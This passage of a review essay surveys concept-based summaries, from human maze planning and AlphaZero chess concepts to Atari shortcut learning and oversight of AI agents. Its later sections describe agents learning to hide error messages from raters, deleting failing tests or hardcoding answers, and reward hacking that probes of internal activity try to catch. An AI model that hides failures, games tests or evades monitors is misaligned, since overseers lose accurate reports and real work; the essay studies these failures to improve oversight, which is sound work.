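as large as possible. Here π_c is the best plan for a maze that contains only the obstacles in c, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. Each step costs 1, so an obstacle is worth including if ignoring it would cost more than one extra step. With seven obstacles there are 128 subsets, and the model evaluates all of them.

The mazes were 11-by-11 grids with a cross of black walls in the middle. Ho and colleagues recruited people online and measured their attention to the obstacles in several ways.

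| Version of the task | People analysed | Measure of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve mazes, obstacles always visible | 161 | Rating of awareness of each obstacle |
| The same mazes, obstacles vanish at the first step | 162 | Rating of awareness |
| Four mazes with relevant obstacles far from the best route | 156 | Memory of obstacle locations for half the people, awareness for the rest |
| The first twelve mazes, each obstacle hidden until the mouse is over it | 167 | Which obstacles people revealed, and for how long |
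| The four special mazes, hidden in the same way | 179 | The same |

The model's predictions matched people's attention on every measure, even after Ho and colleagues controlled for ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal. In the first version, though, an obstacle's distance from the path a person took was a better predictor than the model. That could mean that people remember what they pass. The four special mazes help to rule this out, because some of their relevant obstacles were far from the best route. In those mazes, leaving the model out of the statistical analysis worsened the fit to people's memory by 112 points on a standard scale, while leaving out distance from the path changed the fit by only 6.

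Participants' memory of the maze could also come from looking at it or moving through it, rather than from planning. Ho and colleagues therefore showed the mazes to new participants who had a different task, and had others follow a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. After the researchers accounted for these groups' answers, the model still helped explain the planners' answers.

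The start, the goal and the obstacles all changed from one maze to the next, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the goal. A cleaner test would move only the goal. Still, we wouldn't expect a summary that didn't depend on the task to include a distant obstacle that affects the route but leave out one that doesn't.

The experiments are also consistent with shared concepts. Everyone described every maze with the same vocabulary of walls and obstacles, and only the selection from it varied. Raman and colleagues' method similarly uses a fixed bank of concepts and a short list for each objective. So the natural abstraction hypothesis could be true of the bank even if no short list suits every objective.

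### How people find a simplification

Value-guided construal is circular in the same way as a summary that reports the best action. The model determines which obstacles can be ignored by solving the maze with every possible subset of them, which takes more computation than planning with all the obstacles at once. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people perform this calculation.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a process that takes less computation. At first, a person represents only the start, the goal and the central cross, and imagines moving towards the goal. At each step they look just ahead, add any obstacle in the way to their representation, and plan around it. They gradually forget obstacles that no longer matter.

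Chen and colleagues tested this just-in-time model on Ho and colleagues' data. When people had to reveal obstacles with the mouse, its predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with how often they revealed each one, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. For memory of locations, the two models were nearly tied, at 0.95 and 0.93. In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model also represented fewer obstacles on average, because it never evaluates obstacles on routes it doesn't simulate. If the model is right, two people with the same goal can end up with different summaries because they first thought of different routes.

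The layout of the maze also affects which obstacles people are aware of. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from the first two versions of the task and tested 35 new people while tracking their eye movements. People who were aware of one obstacle also tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours, whether or not these were relevant. The paper's model averages each obstacle's predicted relevance with the mean relevance of its neighbours within three squares. An irrelevant obstacle with a score of 0.1 rises to 0.5 if its only neighbour in that range is a relevant one with a score of 0.9.

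This change improved the predictions in all three datasets. In the new experiment, however, it helped only when relevant obstacles were on both sides of the maze, not when they were mostly on one side. People could also do well when their summaries didn't match the ideal. The new participants solved 95% of the mazes and were faster on trials where value-guided construal explained less of what they had noticed.

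*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses value-guided construal in reverse, to infer the limits of people's attention from their behaviour. In its driving example, a driver fails to slow down for a parked car. An observer who assumes that the driver saw everything may wrongly conclude that the driver doesn't mind hitting the car. To work out someone's objective from their actions, an observer has to know which summary they were using.

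### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Even a large bank of human concepts may lack some that a capable agent uses. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play better than any human by playing only against itself. Yet in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could predict the values of many human chess concepts from activity inside its network. This shows that a system can arrive at human concepts without human data. But AlphaZero and human players have the same objective, winning at chess, so this result doesn't show that different goals lead to the same concepts.

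Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. Let z⁺ be the network's internal activity at some point in the preferred line, and z⁻ its activity at the same point in a rejected line. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

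v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every point along the lines. The weights then measure something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

They kept a concept only if they could teach it to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained this earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder as not new enough, because patterns from human games could account for them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games. This is an imperfect test of novelty, since strong players may know about a pattern that is missing from human games.

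Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
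| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but given how much the changes varied between concepts, it should be at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice 0.3.

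It is harder to know what the grandmasters learned. They may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles to test this. Schut and colleagues had included such a comparison when they taught the computer pupil. They acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely for players this strong, who search for unobvious ideas anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

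One of the puzzles suggests that a new concept might consist of recognizing when a familiar feature matters. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings it back to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later White can give up the queen, which leaves White better if Black's pawn has advanced and lost if it hasn't. Any beginner can see whether the pawn has moved, but the grandmaster missed that this would matter. Schut and colleagues likewise suggest that people and AlphaZero differ partly in which concepts they treat as relevant in a position.

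Some concepts didn't transfer. In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues describe one about playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before studying the solutions, but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards.

The concepts also had no names when the grandmasters studied them. Schut and colleagues described them later and warn that their descriptions may not capture the full idea. They add that a truly new concept may need a new word. To check an agent's summary, someone would have to look at a position and say whether a concept is present. The study didn't test whether the grandmasters could do this, which is a different skill from learning to choose AlphaZero's move.

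## An overseer who sees the agent only through concepts

An agent choosing its next action needs different information from an overseer judging what the agent did, so a list of concepts can be good enough for one but not for the other.

### Choosing and judging

Suppose a care robot looks after two patients at home, and calling a doctor is the best action for each. After the doctor's visit, the first patient has a 90% chance of recovery and the second has a 10% chance. The concept "needs a doctor" merges the two cases, but the robot still chooses the right action because it should call in both. A hospital manager who reads only this concept, however, cannot tell that the second case is an emergency. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, the manager's best estimate is a 50% chance of recovery for each, which is wrong by 40 percentage points in both cases.

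This merger is policy-irrelevant, but it is not a\*-irrelevant because the two cases differ in value. Even a\*-irrelevance is enough for a judge only while the agent behaves optimally, since V\* assumes optimal behaviour. To score what an agent actually did, a judge needs the objective to be expressible, meaning that the concepts and the action determine each reward.

Being able to express an objective in the concepts doesn't guarantee that an agent can use them to choose good actions. In the example of the robot that looks charged, anyone who can see its location can score its runs correctly, but the robot still can't tell whether to drive off or recharge. A closed list of concepts is enough for both scoring and choosing, for every objective it can express. Without closure, a designer has to check the two separately.

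### The wrong paddle in Pong

An overseer may also want to know why an agent scores well. In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) shows that agents had learned to play it by watching the wrong object.

Delfosse and colleagues' concept-based agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in three steps. They first list the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. Next, they compute relations between objects, such as distances and speeds. Finally, they use these numbers to select an action. A small neural network learns this last step, and the researchers convert the network into a decision tree so that a person can follow the comparisons that led to a particular move.

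In Pong, the tree moved the agent's paddle according to its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle, and at least partly ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent was 0.996. As long as they stay this closely correlated, a summary that keeps the opponent and drops the ball loses very little.

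Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged. This removes the cue without changing which moves are best. They also trained a revised agent whose list of objects left out the opponent.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | Play with an invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network that sees the screen | 16.4 | No better than random |
| Concept-based, before the revision | 17.2 | No better than random |
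| Concept-based, after the revision | 17.5 | Still able to play |

For comparison, a random player scores −20.7 in the ordinary game and a human scores 14.6. The revision changed the ordinary score by 0.3 points, but the scores had a spread of nearly 2 points, so an overseer who saw only the scores could not have told the two agents apart. Maps of the parts of the screen that affect a decision, a common way to explain deep networks, did not help either. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the network was playing sensibly.

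The study's conditions were favourable, because its main experiments used accurate concepts from software that reads object descriptions out of the game. Someone also had to look at the tree, notice that it was odd and work out how the opponent moves. The right revision depends on the objective. The position of the other paddle is a poor guide to where the ball is, but it would help an agent aim if it had to beat a cleverer opponent.

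Delfosse and colleagues also used concepts to change the agents' objectives. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points, so a high score doesn't show whether she rescued the joey. With an extra reward for progress towards the joey, the agents completed the level every time. Such rewards can also produce unwanted behaviour. In a skiing game, an agent rewarded for approaching the gates learned to stop between two flags, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for speed. The final agent scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance, −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for a human.

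### Easier games that agents fail

*HackAtari* (2024) offers many more altered Atari games, made by changing values in the console's memory during play. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. The ball is no harder to reach, but the agent can no longer use the opponent's paddle to tell where the ball is going.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of deep agent on this version without retraining them. Five went from winning to losing heavily. The score of one trained with DQN, a standard form of deep Q-learning, fell from 19 to −15. The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, though it had been the second-weakest at ordinary Pong. A higher score in training therefore did not indicate a sounder strategy.

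Across 17 games, the SCoBots lost the least performance of any agent tested, about 20% overall. They coped well with changes of colour, which their concepts can leave out. But every kind of agent that worked from lists or maps of objects still performed much worse under most changes to the gameplay. Non-expert human players, who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, improved in 13 of the 15 games in which Blüml and colleagues compared them with agents.

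Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, because a player that understood the game should find these versions no harder. That conclusion is well supported for Pong, where the decision tree had already revealed the shortcut. In other games, the cause of the drop in score is less clear. When they removed every danger from Kangaroo, DQN's score fell from 9,669 points to 19. DQN may have used the monkeys as a cue, or it may have failed simply because it had never seen a screen without them. The test shows that the agent depends on something that changed, but identifying what it depends on requires a human-readable explanation.

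### Raters who see part of what happened

Overseers inspect agents, and their judgements often become the agents' objective too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs and pick the better one. An algorithm infers from these choices the total reward, or return, that each run deserves, and the agent learns to maximise this return.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze raters who see only part of the state. The raters form a belief about what happened in each run from its log alone. Lang and colleagues assume that raters tend to prefer the run with the higher expected return under that belief, and do so more reliably when the difference is larger. An overseer who reads only concepts is a special case in which the log is a list of concept values. If the objective is expressible, all the histories that fit a log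 have the same return, so a wrong guess about which one occurred does not change the raters' score. Otherwise, their score is an average of the returns of those histories.

In the main example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can try to install a program called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that hides error messages, but then failure subtracts 6. A hidden failure leaves the same log as not trying, with no mention of CUDA.

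Suppose the installation works half the time, and raters who see a silent log think it equally likely that the agent stopped or hid a failure. They value the silent log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A failure that appears in the log gets its true value of −4, so hiding a failure raises the agent's score by 2 points. The table also covers the case in which the installation works one time in ten and the raters are 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

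| Choice after installing the drivers | True value, first case | Value to raters, first case | True value, second case | Value to raters, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training on the raters' choices produces an agent that hides errors. Hiding would stop benefiting the agent only if raters were at least five-sixths sure that a silent log concealed a failure. In the second case, raters are that suspicious, so the agent stops hiding errors, but it attempts an installation it should have skipped because skipping it would look like concealment. Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated feedback for both cases, and the agents behaved this way.

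Their theorem says that one of these two failures always occurs when the raters' view leads training astray. Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs its average return as the raters see it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate a run and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate one. Suppose training prefers a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but earns less. Then E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for that policy, so either E⁺ has gone up or E⁻ has gone down. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent pays a price to make a better impression. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and it doesn't require the agent to have any intention to deceive.

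The mistake arises because the raters' beliefs stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes. Once an agent always tries the installation and always hides errors, a silent log always means a failure. If the raters knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, they would account for this, and J_obs would equal J.

### What feedback leaves open

The algorithm could instead take into account what the raters can't see. If it knows exactly what they believe after each log, their choices determine the expected return of every log, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. But a change to the rewards might alter the returns of some histories while leaving every log's expected return the same. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes to the returns, including zero change, the ambiguity. Feedback determines the objective exactly when this set contains only zero.

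The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the raters' choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the raters consider both kinds equally likely, an algorithm could assign 20 to a success with errors switched off and 0 to an ordinary success, instead of 10 to each, without contradicting any rater's choice. When the installation works half the time, these rewards make hiding errors worth 8 and logging them worth −1.5. An agent trained on them could therefore learn to hide errors even if the algorithm modeled the raters perfectly.

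In a similar example, the algorithm can resolve the ambiguity. An agent installs Python and can then add the NumPy package, whose installer reports only errors. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent may have installed it successfully or stopped after Python. The return of a run is the sum of the rewards for its states, and the algorithm can use other logs, which the raters understand, to work out the return for stopping after Python. It can then subtract this return from the average to recover the value of a silent success.

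In Lang and colleagues' experiments, modelling the raters' beliefs led to the best policy in three of four cases, and ordinary RLHF in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case also left the objective open. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The larger difficulty is that nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible history of a complicated system.

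### Raters who think in features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) simplifies the problem by assuming that people think in features. Each run has a true strength for each feature, and its return is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the person cares about that feature. The person's feedback uses the same weights but applies them to the strengths the person believes are present.

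One of their examples concerns code with four relevant features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A rater scores four pieces of code and notices no vulnerabilities, although the last piece has one. Suppose the rater's weights are −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Code | Strengths the rater believes, in that order | Rater's score |
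|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| C | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0 |
| D, which has an unnoticed vulnerability | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 |

An algorithm given the rater's beliefs can recover the last three weights from these scores, but not the first, because the first column contains only zeros. A weight of +5 for vulnerabilities would fit the feedback just as well as −5, and an agent trained with +5 would write vulnerable code on purpose.

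Adding one more example, code E, solves the problem. E is valid and has a vulnerability that the rater notices, so its score is 3 − 5 = −2. Since D shows that validity is worth 3, the algorithm can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5. It can then correct the rater's score for D from 3 to −2, even though the rater never notices D's vulnerability.

Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. Feedback determines the return of every run if each run's true feature strengths are a weighted sum of the strengths the rater believes are present in some of the examples. In particular, the rater has to notice every kind of fault at least once. A feature missing from an overseer's list of concepts never meets this condition, and more feedback of the same kind doesn't help.

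The algorithm also needs the information that D has a vulnerability, so something has to detect faults that the rater misses. Lang and Forré propose using the internal activity of a very capable AI model as the true feature strengths. A second version of the model, either an earlier and weaker one or the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, would stand in for the rater's beliefs. The algorithm would fit the weights to human feedback using the second version and then apply them to the first. They have not tested this, and they describe matching the rater's beliefs as its most speculative part. A model that imitates a person's answers may still internally represent what the person would have missed.

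### When the owner starts to care about the tests

Feedback can also fail because the overseer's values change after the concepts are chosen. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix software and cares only that the tests pass. The company's monitor records two concepts, "all remaining tests pass" and "the work is finished". The agent can make the tests pass by repairing the code or by deleting the tests that fail. Both are equally good under the company's objective, so the monitor doesn't need concepts that distinguish them.

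Later the company decides that the tests matter too. A repair and a deletion leave the same record, so no rule the monitor applies to that record can tell them apart. If it raises an alarm at random for a tenth of finished jobs, it catches a tenth of the deletions but also stops a tenth of the repairs.

Penalties don't help either. Suppose passing is worth 1, a repair takes effort worth 0.3 and a deletion takes effort worth 0.1.

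| Penalty for a record that says "pass" | Repair | Delete | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |

Deletion is always worth 0.2 more than repair, so as the penalty rises, repair becomes worse than doing nothing before deletion does. If the penalty is large enough, the agent does no work at all.

If the tests are intact when the agent starts, it can satisfy the company's new objective using only the two concepts, by repairing the code whenever a test fails. But the company cannot tell from those two concepts whether the agent did this.

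Adding the concept "the original tests are intact" lets the monitor enforce the new objective. But the concept doesn't cover later concerns, such as whether the agent has written code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation.

### Reading concepts inside a language model

A monitor can also look for concepts in a model's internal activity. This may distinguish a repair from a deletion even when the results look the same, because the model has to produce them differently. Lang and Forré cite earlier work that could sometimes predict from a language model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even when the model's output indicated the opposite.

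*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) applies this idea to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the evaluator instead of doing the task. The method represents a concept such as "shortcut" as a direction in the model's internal activity. Throughout training, it measures how far each of the model's attempts at a task points in that direction.

The "shortcut" direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 97, meaning that when one hack was paired with one other attempt, the hack scored higher 97% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57, so the result doesn't merely reflect writing style. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated gave weaker and less consistent results. *From Rebound to Remedy* interprets this as a sign that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic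 shortcut-taking. Monitoring "deception" would therefore have caught these hacks less reliably than monitoring "shortcut", even though deception is a natural concept for an overseer to choose.

An AUC of 97 still leaves many false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose the scores of hacks and honest attempts follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 5% of honest attempts then catches about 85% of hacks. In 10,000 attempts with 100 hacks, the monitor would flag about 85 hacks and 495 honest attempts, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. The monitor would be useful for deciding which attempts a person should read, but not for punishing a model automatically.

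Punishing a high "shortcut" score would also change what the score measures. If developers train a model to keep the score low, it becomes part of the objective, and training favours both honest work and any hack that the direction misses. The CUDA agent learned to hide errors under the same kind of pressure.

### More concepts, raw records and unfamiliar states

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists unnamed concepts and side-channels among the remedies for leakage. These help a model choose, but an overseer who reads only the named concepts sees no more than before.

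Adding a named concept helps only if the model detects it properly. Sinha and Zhang report that concept bottlenecks still gave values for a concept after experimenters had covered the part of the picture that showed it. Presumably the models inferred the concept from its usual surroundings. A monitor with the same weakness might report that the tests are intact because they usually are when the work is finished. Other researchers altered pictures so that a model reported different concepts but gave the same answer. An overseer who read only the concepts would then get a false explanation of a decision that had not changed. Sinha and Zhang compare ten designs on six desirable properties, including resistance to such attacks, and none has all six.

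Raw records are a safeguard when the concepts leave out something nobody thought to include. A company that has kept every file change can search its old jobs for deleted tests once it starts to care about them, which it couldn't do if it had kept only "pass" and "finished". Nobody has time to read every record, but occasional checks can be enough. In the example with the tests, deletion is worth 0.2 more to the agent than repair. If the company inspects a random 5% of jobs in full, any penalty above 4 for a deleted test makes repair the better choice for the agent, because 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The company can also use the inspections to estimate how common deletion is. If the agent deletes tests in 2% of its jobs, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one case.

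Lang and colleagues likewise suggest combining a few laborious judgements based on the full state with many easier ones based on part of it. They also suggest letting raters ask the agent about what they can't see, which would require a way to get truthful answers in terms that people understand.

A monitor can also flag states that differ from those in training and pass them to a person. Sinha and Zhang mention one design, GlanceNets, that rejects unfamiliar inputs in this way. In the version of Pong with an invisible opponent, a simple check would detect the missing object. When the opponent stands still instead, the ball and both paddles are all in ordinary places, and only the combination is unusual, because the opponent is no longer level with the ball. A detector has to check concepts together to catch this. It cannot detect the deleted tests from the company's two concepts, because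 every successful job also produces "pass" and "finished" together.
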